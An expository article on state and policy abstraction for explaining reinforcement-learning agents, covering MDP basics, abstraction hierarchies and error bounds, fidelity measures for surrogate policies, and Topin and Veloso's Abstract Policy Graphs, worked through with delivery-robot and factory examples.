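# State and policy abstraction for making AI decision-makers easier to understand

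## States, policies and what it means to simplify them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine, such as a video game player or a warehouse robot, that acts step by step in some environment. At each step it picks an action based on its current situation. There are often far too many possible situations for a person to survey. Abstraction reduces how much a person has to examine, either by treating groups of situations as one or by describing long stretches of behaviour as single steps. Researchers first used it to save computation, and since the 2010s they have also used it to help people understand what an agent does and why. However, a description short enough to read may leave out information that a decision depended on.

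### A robot with a parcel

Most of this research treats the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with five parts. For example, a delivery robot might have to fetch one parcel from a mail room and carry it along a corridor to hand it over in an office. The first part of the model is the set of states. A ground state is one fully detailed situation, which here means where the robot is and whether it is carrying the parcel. With three possible places, there are six ground states. The second part is the set of actions, which are forward (towards the office), back (towards the mail room), pick up and hand over.

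The third part, the transition function T, gives the probability of each next state after each action. In a crowded corridor, "forward" might work nine times in ten, but in the figures below it always works. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, here 10 for handing over the parcel, which ends the errand, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9 now. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

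A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over every possible next state s′.

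For the robot, the best action in each state and the value of that state are as follows.

| Robot's place | Carrying the parcel | Not carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | forward, 8.10 | pick up, 7.29 |
| Corridor | forward, 9.00 | back, 6.56 |
| Office | hand over, 10.00 | back, 5.90 |

Suppose the robot is in the corridor with the parcel. Going forward has an action value of 9. Going back has an action value of 7.29, even if the robot acts perfectly from then on, because the detour delays delivery by two steps. That one mistake therefore loses 1.71 in value.

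In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transitions and rewards and has to find a good policy by trial and error. In planning, a program has a model of the task from the start and searches it for a plan. A typical planning model consists of fluents, which are facts that can be true or false ("the robot is in the corridor", "the robot holds the parcel"), a start, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the facts. The precondition of "pick up" is that the robot and the parcel are both in the mail room, and its effect is that the robot holds the parcel. If the robot starts in the office with empty hands, the shortest plan has six actions: back, back, pick up, forward, forward, hand over. Unlike a policy, which covers every state, such a plan covers only one starting point.

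### States, policies and stretches of time

A designer can simplify the states, the policy, or the length of time that each step of the description covers. An abstraction map φ simplifies the states. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) defines φ as a function that assigns each ground state to an abstract state, typically with far fewer abstract states than ground states. The simplest way to build this map is to drop a feature from the state.

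If the robot has a battery with 100 charge levels and the corridor has a light that is on or off, the six ground states become 1,200. A map that drops the light merges these states in pairs, leaving 600. As long as the light affects neither the robot's movements nor its rewards, the robot can earn as much reward with the merged states as with the full set.

Dropping "carrying the parcel" from the original model, by contrast, turns six states into three but leaves no single action that suits the whole abstract state "corridor". That state now contains one ground state where the robot should go forward and one where it should go back. With one fixed action there, the robot would either always go forward and never return for the parcel, or always go back and never get a parcel past the corridor.

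The merger also makes the model's predictions less reliable. Whether "hand over" earns a reward in the office now depends on whether the robot visited the mail room earlier, so the current abstract state is no longer enough to predict what happens next, and the Markov property is lost. The usual solution is to average over the merged states. If the robot carries a parcel on half its visits to the office, the averaged model predicts a reward of 5 for "hand over", which the robot never receives. In a planning model, merging states means deleting a fluent, and the typical harm is that actions look possible when they are not. Without the fluent "the office door is unlocked", for example, the robot appears able to enter even when the door is locked.

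A map can simplify states in ways other than removing features. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, gives the example of a robot that sees a chessboard through a camera. Images of the same position vary with the angle, the lighting and the style of the pieces, and a useful map sends all of them to the same eight-by-eight array. Konidaris points out that the chess program AlphaZero was given this array, so people had already done the abstraction before learning began.

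Simplifying a policy means finding a shorter way to state it. One way is to merge states that the policy treats alike. The robot's best policy takes six entries in the table but only four rules. With the parcel, the robot hands it over in the office and goes forward anywhere else. Without the parcel, it picks it up in the mail room and goes back anywhere else. These rules give the right action in every state but leave out each state's value. For example, the mail room and the corridor share the rule "go forward" when the robot is loaded, though the corridor is one step nearer to delivery. The rules are therefore enough to predict which way the robot will turn, but not how long the parcel will take.

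Temporal abstraction shortens the description of a plan by grouping actions into longer steps. "Fetch the parcel, then deliver it" covers all six actions of the plan in two steps. The standard formal version of such a step is the option. Konidaris lists its three components: the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. "Fetch" can start in any state where the robot is empty-handed and stops once the robot holds the parcel.

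Grouping states and grouping actions can conflict. Konidaris warns that it is easy to build abstract states for which no workable options exist, because nothing guarantees that the agent can get from one group to another. If the abstract states leave out "carrying", "go from the corridor and deliver" looks like a sensible step, but an empty-handed robot in the corridor cannot take it.

### Who makes the decisions

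The robot's actions may be chosen by a neural network with perhaps millions of weights, and nobody can read a rule off those weights. One remedy is to build a simple model afterwards, called a surrogate, that describes the network's choices while the network stays in use. The alternative is to let a simple model, such as a short list of rules, make the decisions itself. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "explainability" for after-the-fact methods and "interpretability" for a property of the deciding model, though it notes that many authors treat the words as synonyms. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design and 34 on surrogates, half of which use decision trees.

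The distinction matters because it determines whether an error misleads people or makes the agent perform worse. Suppose the network sends the robot to its charger when the battery falls to 15%, and a surrogate puts the threshold at 20%. The robot's deliveries are unaffected, but a colleague who has read the surrogate's rule and sees the battery at 18% will wrongly expect the robot to leave. Now suppose the 20% rule actually runs the robot. The colleague's prediction is correct, but the robot makes extra trips to the charger. The relevant measure for a surrogate is therefore its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original, while for a simple model in charge it is how much reward the agent earns.

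Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find that surrogates can reach reasonable fidelity and performance, but that the user still gets an explanation of the approximation, not of the original policy. They also note that a surrogate that learns by imitation is trained only on the states in its examples and may fail in new ones. A surrogate fitted to ordinary weekdays could be badly wrong during a fire drill, when people most need to know where the robot will go.

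That is a good argument for using the simple model to make decisions where it performs well enough, but a simple model is not necessarily readable. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* observes that a person can work through a small decision tree by hand but not a very deep one, and that a network with only a few hidden nodes may be easier to follow than a huge tree. The inputs must also mean something to the reader, since even a two-line rule explains very little if it is about "feature 37".

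### What people want from an explanation

How much detail a person needs depends on their goal. Someone walking down the corridor wants to predict the robot's next action, and the four rules are enough for that.

The person waiting for the parcel may instead ask why the robot turned back when it could have come to the office. The action the person expected, here "forward", is called the foil. A list of chosen actions is not enough to answer this question because it contains no information about the options the robot passed over. An answer must either give the reason (the robot is not carrying anything yet) or compare the action values, which for the empty-handed robot in the corridor are 6.56 for going back and 5.31 for going forward.

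A building manager deciding whether the robot can work unsupervised at night has to judge its overall competence, and single decisions are little evidence of that. Milani and colleagues regard explanations of long-term behaviour as critical for judging this, but less studied than explanations of individual actions. Saulières similarly sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action.

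An engineer correcting a mistake may need details that other readers do not. Suppose the robot misreads door signs when the corridor light is off. A description that leaves out the light would serve most readers on most days, but it would hide the fault from the engineer. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of inspection among the operational reasons for wanting a readable policy, because engineers can check before deployment whether decisions rest on meaningful relations or on accidents of the training data. It also gives ethical and legal reasons, such as establishing who is responsible after an accident. Whether an abstraction is good therefore depends on its purpose, and a designer who does not know that purpose has no sound basis for deciding what to leave out.

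### From cheaper planning to explanation

The early work aimed to make planning programs better at solving problems and did not consider any of these readers. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, presented ABSTRIPS, a planning program that used a series of descriptions of the same problem, each more detailed than the one before. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, a later reconstruction, credits it as the first system to build such hierarchies automatically, but also finds a hidden assumption that the preconditions the program sets aside as details are independent of each other. Where they are not, abstraction can make the planner slower. The delivery robot could have this problem if the program set aside both "the door is open" and "the gripper is free", because the robot needs a free gripper to open the door and is holding a parcel. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical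 planning* nevertheless proves that a hierarchy can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, under assumptions that are hard to guarantee in general.

Researchers grouped states in Markov decision processes for the same reason. Abel traces the practice to Whitt's 1978 research on approximate dynamic programming, a way of computing the values of states from one another. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, likewise propose abstraction to counter the combinatorial explosion in planning and learning. Abel asks that an abstraction make decisions efficient, preserve the quality of solutions and be easy to construct. He does not require that people be able to understand it, so an abstraction could meet all three requirements by merging states that have similar action values but nothing in common that a person could name.

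In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used the technique to explain deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate action values from the screen images of Atari games. They recorded 120,000 game states along with the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and drew a map on which states with similar activity lie close together. They then coloured the map by features such as the ball's position and grouped the states by hand.

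For Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the groups showed that the policy had two stages. The agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then kept the ball above the bricks. The groups also showed that when few bricks were left, the ball could get stuck in a repeating pattern of bounces that hit no bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the network scored about 5,000 points against roughly 100,000 for human experts, the agent never collected more than two divers, although the large rewards require six. Having a diver on board did not raise the network's estimate of its future reward. An engineer could not have located these problems from the total score alone.

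Zahavy and colleagues also automated the grouping, combining groups of states with the stretches of behaviour that lead from one group to another. They limited the search to 15 to 25 groups because they judged larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. A test in a small grid world had much the same problem as the robot's missing "carrying" feature. The agent had to reach a ball and return, and the two routes overlapped, so groups based on the original coordinates did not match what the agent was doing. Once the researchers gave the return journey its own region of the map, the groups matched the agent's skills.

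Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, extended the idea from analysts to people who work alongside robots. Their system describes a robot's policy and answers both general and targeted questions. They applied it to controllers with hand-written conditional logic and to learned ones, including those using deep reinforcement learning. One aim was to let non-experts diagnose faults. Milani and colleagues place it among the methods that fill in sentence templates, which tend to be clearer than free-form text but can express only what the template allows.

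## What an abstraction preserves and what it can cost

Zahavy and colleagues grouped Atari game states by the activity of a neural network. This did not guarantee that the states in a group had the same best action or led to similar situations. The mathematical theory of abstraction instead starts by specifying what merged states must have in common, then derives what a planner, a learning agent or a reader can safely infer from the groups.

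### Five rules for merging states

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the rules behind earlier methods into five types, ordered from strictest to loosest. The strictest merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each abstract state. This relation is called bisimulation, a term from the study of concurrent computer systems. Under this rule, the delivery robot's corridor with the light on can be merged with the same corridor with the light off.

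A looser rule requires only that merged states have the same action values under every policy, even if the rewards come about differently. The next rule requires this only under the best policy. A still looser rule requires merged states to share their best action and its value, but the values of other actions may differ. The loosest rule requires only that merged states share the same best action.

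Each condition follows from the stricter one before it, so a looser rule can merge every pair of states that a stricter rule can, and often more. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the map a looser rule produces "coarser". For example, the robot's six ground states all have different values, so any rule that compares values keeps them separate. The best-action rule merges them into four groups, one for each rule in the short version of the robot's policy.

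Grouping states more coarsely supports fewer conclusions. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list what happens when a program plans in the abstract model and when an agent uses Q-learning in it. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

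| Merged states share | Policy from planning | Policy from Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | optimal | optimal |
| Action values under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| Action values under the best policy | optimal | optimal |
| Best action and its value | optimal | optimal, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | can be suboptimal | can be suboptimal |

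Groups formed under the loosest rule can describe a finished policy perfectly and still be a bad basis for planning a new one, because they hide how good each state is. Suppose a loaded robot can deliver to office A, two steps away, for a reward of 10, or to office B, one step away, for a reward of 2. "Hand over" is the best action in both offices, so the rule merges them, and the averaged model predicts a reward of 6 in either. With γ at 0.9, going to B appears to be worth 5.4 and going to A 4.86, so the planner chooses B, although the true values are 1.8 for B and 8.1 for A. Someone who only wants to know what the robot does on reaching an office can still rely on the merged group, because "hand over" is correct in both.

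Walsh and colleagues show the differences in a small grid world. Each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action advances the counter and incurs a penalty of 1, and another changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. With 100 colours and 100 counter values, each position has 10,000 versions. Merging states with the same action values under the best policy removes the counter but leaves 100 versions of each position, one for each colour. The colour remains because it affects the penalty for changing colour, even though the best policy never uses that action. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for that action removes the colour too, leaving one version of each position. Merging by the best action alone keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

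A planner can still find the best policy without the colour in its model, but a reader cannot use that model to work out how much worse it would have been to change the colour in a given state. Merging states that share a best action and its value can lose the values of rejected actions, which are needed to compare the chosen action with a foil.

The best-action rule still has practical advantages. Jong and Stone proposed ignoring a feature when the states it separates share the same best action. They note that this test requires only a learned policy, whereas comparing rewards and transitions requires the true model of the environment. Unlike a bisimulation, the test also does not depend on how the designer groups other states.

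### What carries over from the original system

Bisimulation requires keeping the most detail, but it preserves far more than the best policy. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a map that commutes with the system's dynamics. Taking a step in the original system and then finding the resulting state's group gives the same result as finding the starting state's group and then taking a step in the abstract system.

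They prove two theorems about such maps. Under the first, if a property that persists from step to step, such as "the robot will never run flat", holds in the original system, it also holds in the abstract system when carried over to the groups. The second lets an engineer check a claim about abstract states in the original system, provided that every abstract state contains at least one ground state. A safety claim that holds for a group also holds for each of its members, because merged states have the same possible futures. This would not follow if the map merged a full battery with an almost empty one.

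Zhang and colleagues also explain why equal value is a weaker reason to merge two states. Two states can have the same value because a difference in immediate reward cancels out a difference in later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 9 now is worth as much as a reward of 10 one step later. If a model merges two such states, its value estimate is exact, but a person waiting for a parcel cannot tell from that estimate whether delivery is happening now or one step later.

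Papers define "bisimulation" differently. Zhang and colleagues show that their condition is equivalent to both bisimulation and what Li and colleagues called model irrelevance. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* uses "bisimulation" for a weaker condition, which is implied by model irrelevance but allows coarser groups. A claim that a model "preserves bisimulation" therefore means little unless its author defines the term.

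### When merged states are only similar

In a realistic task, two states are seldom exactly alike. Abel and colleagues therefore allow merged states to differ slightly and ask how much reward this can cost. Their central quantity is the abstraction error ε. To find it, take every pair of merged states and every action, compare the two action values under the best policy, and keep the largest difference. A planner then solves the abstract model, and the agent uses the resulting policy in the original environment, taking the same action in all the states of a group. From any starting state s, the value loss obeys

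V\*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where V\* is the value of the best policy and V_φ the value of the policy from the abstract model.

The formula combines three ways in which small errors grow. First, an error of up to ε can enter the abstract model's action values at every step. Later errors are discounted, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the value of the chosen action may be too high by this amount and the value of the best action too low by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the result by another 1/(1 − γ).

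The bound is 200ε when γ is 0.9 and 20,000ε when γ is 0.99. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and they note that the bound is meaningless once it reaches that number. This happens when ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and values run from 0 to 10. This limit shrinks as γ rises, so if an agent plans further ahead, the states grouped together must be even more similar for the bound to be meaningful.

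Merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities has the same problem. The bound that Abel and colleagues give for that rule has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator and also grows with the number of ground states, since tiny differences in many probabilities can add up. Exact bisimulation is the safest rule in the hierarchy, but its approximate version has a weaker guarantee than merging by similar action values.

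### Four states in a loop

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies agents that translate a state into yes-or-no concepts that people understand, then choose an action from the answers. It uses ε to select the concepts. In an example small enough to check by hand, four states form a loop, so going right from state 4 leads to state 1. The agent can go left, stay or go right. Every action gives a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3, and 0 in states 2 and 4.

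With γ at 0.9, the best policy is to stay in state 1 or 3 forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 2 or 4, the agent should move to a rewarding state, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This policy gives the following action values.

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

If the agent is equally likely to start in any state, the mean value is 9.5. Suppose the agent can use only one concept. The concept "Is the number even?" merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The rows of the table match within each group, so ε is 0 and the mean value is still 9.5. This merger is also a bisimulation, since moving from an odd state always leads to an even one.

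Grouping states by whether their number is divisible by three keeps state 3 separate and merges states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in states 2 and 4, so ε is 1.9. In an averaged model that gives the three merged states equal weight, the best action for them is to move, say to the right. The agent then earns 9.1 from state 1, 9 from state 2, 10 from state 3 and 8.19 from state 4, a mean of about 9.07. The mean loss is about 4.5%, and the largest loss from any starting state is 0.9.

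The bound for this merger is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. It is correct, since the loss of 0.9 is less than 380, but it isn't useful, because no policy in this task can lose more than 10.

Most of the gap comes from assuming that the agent repeats its mistakes. The bound allows errors of up to 19 in the abstract model's action values, but the largest actual error is 2.17 (the model's value for staying in state 1 is 7.83, and the true value is 10). It allows one wrong choice to reduce value by up to 38, but leaving state 1 reduces it by 0.9. The bound also allows for a wrong choice at every step, although in the loop the agent makes the mistake at most once before it reaches state 3 and stays there.

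Building the abstract model differently can make the same merger lose far more value. Vereecken and colleagues emphasise that a map from ground states to groups does not determine a single abstract model, because the designer must also choose how much weight each ground state gets in the averages. If all the data for the group came from state 1, every action would appear to give a reward of 1 and lead back into the group, so staying would look as good as moving. An agent that then stayed in state 2 or 4 would receive no reward, a loss of 9, and the mean value would fall to 5. The bound is 380 in this case too, so it cannot be used to tell a mild loss from a nearly total one.

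Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, use a bound on how much reward an agent can lose when states are merged in a task of fixed length H. The bound is H times the largest difference in reward between merged states, plus half of H² times the largest difference in their transitions. They prove that it is tight up to a constant factor, meaning that in some tasks an agent loses a fixed fraction of that amount. For a ten-step version of the loop with states 1, 2 and 4 merged, the bound is 110, although the agent can collect at most 10. Because the bound has to cover the worst possible task, a designer who wants a useful number for a particular task usually has to test the policy there.

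Splitting groups until the model looks accurate is not a reliable remedy either. In *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues prove that finer groups can give worse value estimates. They had expected better ones, because finer groups improve lower bounds on cost in classical planning. In one of their examples, three states each give a reward of 1 per step, and from each of them the agent has a 70% chance of staying among the three. A model that merges them gives the exact value, 3.33. If the designer separates one state from the other two and records a range of probabilities for each move, the model no longer captures that the chances of staying always add up to 70%, and the value of the pair becomes a range from 2.89 to 3.89. All three ways of splitting the group make the estimate worse.

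### Different measures of fidelity

A designer can also measure how closely a simplified policy follows the original, but different measures can give conflicting results. Action agreement is the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action. Value loss is the expected reward lost by acting on the simplified policy. A third measure is accuracy in predicting later actions. The simplified model forecasts a whole sequence of actions from a starting state, and the score is the share of steps at which the original agent takes the forecast action.

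Suppose the original agent in the loop stays in states 1 and 3 and goes right from 2 and 4. The simplified policy stays in 3 and goes right everywhere else, so the two differ only in state 1. The table gives the scores for these two policies. Measures that involve time use ten steps from each of the four starting states.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Action agreement, counting each state once | 75% |
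| Action agreement in the states the original agent visits | 52.5% |
| Action agreement in the states the simplified policy visits | 95% |
| Later actions predicted correctly | 90% |
| Mean value kept if the simplified policy takes over | 95.5% |

Agreement is lowest in the states that the original agent visits because, from two of the four starts, that agent settles in state 1, where the simplified policy is always wrong. When the simplified policy is in control, it leaves state 1 immediately, so it rarely makes that error. People who read a surrogate are watching the original agent, so 52.5% is the relevant figure for them, and a developer who reported 95% would mislead them.

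The 90% is also misleading about where the agent is. From state 1, the model predicts that the agent will move right twice and then stay. The agent actually stays from the beginning, so the model gets the first two actions wrong and the rest right. But its forecast ends with the agent in state 3, while the agent is still in state 1. Anyone using the forecast to find the agent would go to the wrong place every time after the first step.

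A policy can have low agreement with the original and still earn the same reward. If a second policy goes left from states 2 and 4 and stays put in states 1 and 3, it matches the original in only half the states but earns exactly as much, because the two directions are equally good. It would still be a poor guide for someone standing in the corridor who wants to know which way a robot will turn.

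A simplified policy can agree with the original in almost every state and still perform much worse. For example, a delivery robot might have 1,000 possible states, one of which is beside a stairwell. If the simplified policy matches the original in the other 999 states but drives into the stairwell in that one, its action agreement is 99.9%. If every delivery route passes the stairwell, no parcel arrives. If only one delivery in a thousand passes it, the average delivery reward falls by 0.1%, and a building manager would see no cause for alarm in either number. But if each delivery earns 10 and each fall costs 10,000 in repairs, the average reward falls to about zero, with the same 99.9% agreement. Because the state is rare, a test on a few hundred ordinary deliveries could easily miss the problem. An evaluation should therefore supplement averages with another figure, such as the largest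 loss from any starting state, and deliberately search for situations in which a wrong action causes a large loss.

Prediction scores are especially unreliable when a model predicts its own groups instead of something outside itself. In the loop, an agent that treats 1, 2 and 4 as one state and always stays there will correctly predict that it remains in the group, even while it earns nothing in state 2. Kandemir and Çelikok prove more generally that an agent can go wrong if it chooses its abstraction by how well each candidate predicts its own labels. It can settle on one that merges states with different best actions, and the data it then gathers never reveal the mistake, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An agent that judges every candidate by a common target, the value function, avoids this problem.

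### How much detail a task needs

The stricter abstraction rules often merge nothing, and the looser ones can merge too much. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) replaces the choice between rules with an adjustable setting. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, studies how many bits a description needs for a given amount of error. Here, the rate is the amount of information that the abstract states and actions retain about the original ones. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus a discounted measure of how far apart their next states are. It is zero for pairs that are equivalent under bisimulation and increases as pairs behave less alike.

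The method minimises

rate for states + λ × rate for actions + β × average distortion.

Increasing β gives accuracy more weight relative to brevity, so the abstraction goes from coarse to fine. The weight λ sets how strongly the method compresses actions compared with states. A ground state can belong partly to several abstract states, with a probability for each, so the level of detail changes smoothly.

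Rosas also proves that the error in the estimated values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how badly that problem represents the real one. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error, because until then extra detail would not fix the main source of error. After that, further practice on the same abstraction would reduce only the learning error.

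Rosas tested the method on three standard tasks: navigating four connected rooms, driving a taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The percentages are the share of the original state-action pairs that remained at the first stage where the agent's policy was optimal, measured by an information-based effective count. "Exact with actions" also merges actions that play the same role under different names.

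| Task | Original pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact with actions | Rosas's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation therefore simplified none of the tasks, although an agent could act optimally with a third of the information or less. The unnecessary detail was mostly in the states in Four Rooms and mostly in the actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. Rosas points out that exact methods keep all the information about values, while the adaptive method discards whatever the optimal policy does not need. Someone comparing the chosen action with an alternative might need some of the discarded information.

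A description that uses fewer bits can still be hard to read. In a further experiment, an agent maintained a ring of up to seven computers that could fail and cause their neighbours to fail. Rosas checked whether the abstract states corresponded to anything a person could name. The states shared about one bit of information with the number of failed machines and slightly more with the local patterns of failure. This is encouraging because the abstractions reflected the structure of the problem, but overlapping, probabilistic groups that correlate with the number of failed machines are much harder to use than the number itself. Where people need to interpret the result, Rosas suggests using groups with sharp boundaries instead and controlling the detail through the number of groups.

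Other researchers usually count parts of the description, such as the nodes in a decision tree, its depth or the number of features it uses. Raman and colleagues limit the number of concepts because additional ones can make a policy harder to interpret. These counts are easy to compute and allow comparisons between models, but they reveal little. In the loop, "Is the number even?" and "Is the number divisible by three?" each use one feature and need a tree with one decision node, yet one preserves everything and the other reduces the agent's reward.

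The counts can also conflict. Ten yes-or-no concepts can define up to 1,024 abstract states, though Raman and colleagues find that agents visit only a small subset in practice. A decision tree ten levels deep can have between 10 and 1,023 decision nodes. Someone tracing a single decision follows at most ten of them, so depth is a reasonable guide to their effort. An engineer checking the whole policy has to read every node, so the total matters more. Counting features ignores how complicated each one is, so a weighted sum of forty sensor readings counts as one feature.

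To find out whether people understand a description, researchers have to show it to them, ask what the agent will do in new situations and count the correct answers. A longer description can score higher on such a test. For example, "charge below 20%, unless the office is one step away" takes more nodes than "charge below 20%". But if the robot finishes a nearly complete delivery before charging, a reader of the shorter rule will wrongly expect it to turn back when it is one step from the office.

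## Abstract Policy Graphs: a policy drawn as a map of grouped states

A list of grouped states shows an agent's next action but not where that action leads. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore draw the policy as a graph. Each node of an Abstract Policy Graph is a group of ground states that the agent treats alike, labeled with the action it takes there. Each edge leads to a group that the agent may reach next and is labeled with the probability of that move. A reader can look for loops and common routes, or follow the agent several steps ahead from a chosen node.

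The graph is a surrogate for the policy. Saulières counts nine surrogates that take the form of a graph, including this one, and two of the nine are for teams of agents. The graph has edges only for actions the agent chooses, so on its own it cannot show what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action (a foil).

### Splitting states by value

The algorithm needs a policy, its value function and a record of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. Training usually produces all three. The policy must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The features must be yes-or-no facts, so a designer would first have to turn a battery level into a question such as "Is the charge below 20%?"

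1. Discard every transition in which the agent took an action that the finished policy would not take. Sort the rest by action, which gives one starting group per action.
2. In each group, calculate how important each feature is to the value of the states.
3. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group in two according to whether the feature is present.
4. Recalculate the importances in the two new groups and repeat, until no feature in any group exceeds a chosen threshold.
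5. Count the transitions between groups. If 30 of the 100 transitions in one group end in another, the edge between them gets a probability of 0.3. Transitions that finish the task lead to a separate end node.

The importance of a feature f within a group is

I_f = (V₀ − V₁) × √(p₀ × p₁),

where V₀ is the mean value of the states without the feature, V₁ the mean value of those with it, and p₀ and p₁ the shares of the group that each makes up. The sign gives the direction of the effect, and the algorithm uses only the size. A feature that is the same throughout a group has an importance of 0, so the algorithm never splits a group twice on the same feature. This keeps the running time manageable: it grows in proportion to the number of transitions and, at worst, with the square of the number of features.

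Ideally, a group would contain states from which the agent takes the same actions at every later step. Topin and Veloso considered testing for this directly, but that would require calculating what happens in all future states. They instead use the value function, which already summarizes expected future reward and is available after training. They reason that two states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

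### A factory with four items

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, an artificial production task in which making one item may require others and usually uses them up. In their four-item example, the goal is to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4 but doesn't help reach the goal. The agent can hold one of each item, and each action makes the item with the same number, so a4 makes item 4. Every step carries a penalty of 1 except the one that completes item 1, and there is no discounting.

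Each state is written as four digits that show which items the agent has, so 0010 means it has only item 3. From 0000, the best plan is a4, a3, a4, a1. The agent makes item 4, uses it up to make item 3, makes another item 4 and combines it with item 3. Each of the first three steps subtracts 1, which gives 0000 a value of −3. Holding item 2 changes nothing, so the eight unfinished states form four pairs that differ only in item 2.

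| States | Useful items held | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0100 | none | a4 | −3 |
| 0001, 0101 | item 4 | a3 | −2 |
| 0010, 0110 | item 3 | a4 | −1 |
| 0011, 0111 | items 3 and 4 | a1 | 0 |

Suppose the record contains one transition from each state. Sorting by action gives three groups. Within each of the a1 and a3 groups, all values are equal, so every feature has an importance of 0. In the a4 group, which has four states, the two without item 3 have a mean value of −3 and the two with it have a mean of −1. The importance of item 3 is therefore (−3 + 1) × √(½ × ½) = −1, with a magnitude of 1. The mean value is −2 both with and without item 2, so its importance is 0. No state in the group has item 1 or item 4.

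With any threshold below 1, the algorithm splits the a4 group on item 3 and then stops. Counting transitions gives a chain in which every edge has a probability of 1:

nothing useful (a4) → item 4 (a3) → item 3 (a4) → items 3 and 4 (a1) → end.

The graph has half as many nodes as there were unfinished states, plus the end node, and the description no longer includes item 2. A reader can predict the whole sequence of actions from any starting point.

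With a threshold of exactly 1, however, the a4 group stays whole, because an importance has to exceed the threshold to cause a split. Topin and Veloso chose 1 for their tests, following a guideline that the threshold should equal the smallest gap in action value between the best and second-best actions. The group's single node leads to a3 half the time and to a1 the other half. For an agent that starts with nothing, the graph gives a 50% chance of making item 1 straight after item 4, which is impossible without item 3. It gives the agent's real sequence of actions a probability of only 25%.

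Topin and Veloso also use the splits to explain single decisions by listing the features that place a state in its group. This list can leave out the features that determined the action, since the algorithm sorts states by action before splitting them. The a1 group here is never split, so its list is empty, yet the agent would choose differently if it lost item 3 or item 4. A reader can recover the missing conditions by checking which features all the states in a group share. In an eight-item example where item 1 requires only items 2 and 3, one group consists of all the states in which the agent holds both, and the agent always makes item 1 there. An operator can therefore confirm that the agent has learned the rule.

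### Tests on up to a billion states

For their tests, Topin and Veloso generated 100 random versions of PrereqWorld for each setting. In some versions an agent always lost the items it used, and in others it kept each one with a certain probability, so the results of its actions were random. They calculated the policies and values with value iteration, which updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. The graphs were built on exact values, whereas a neural network trained on a realistic task gives only estimates.

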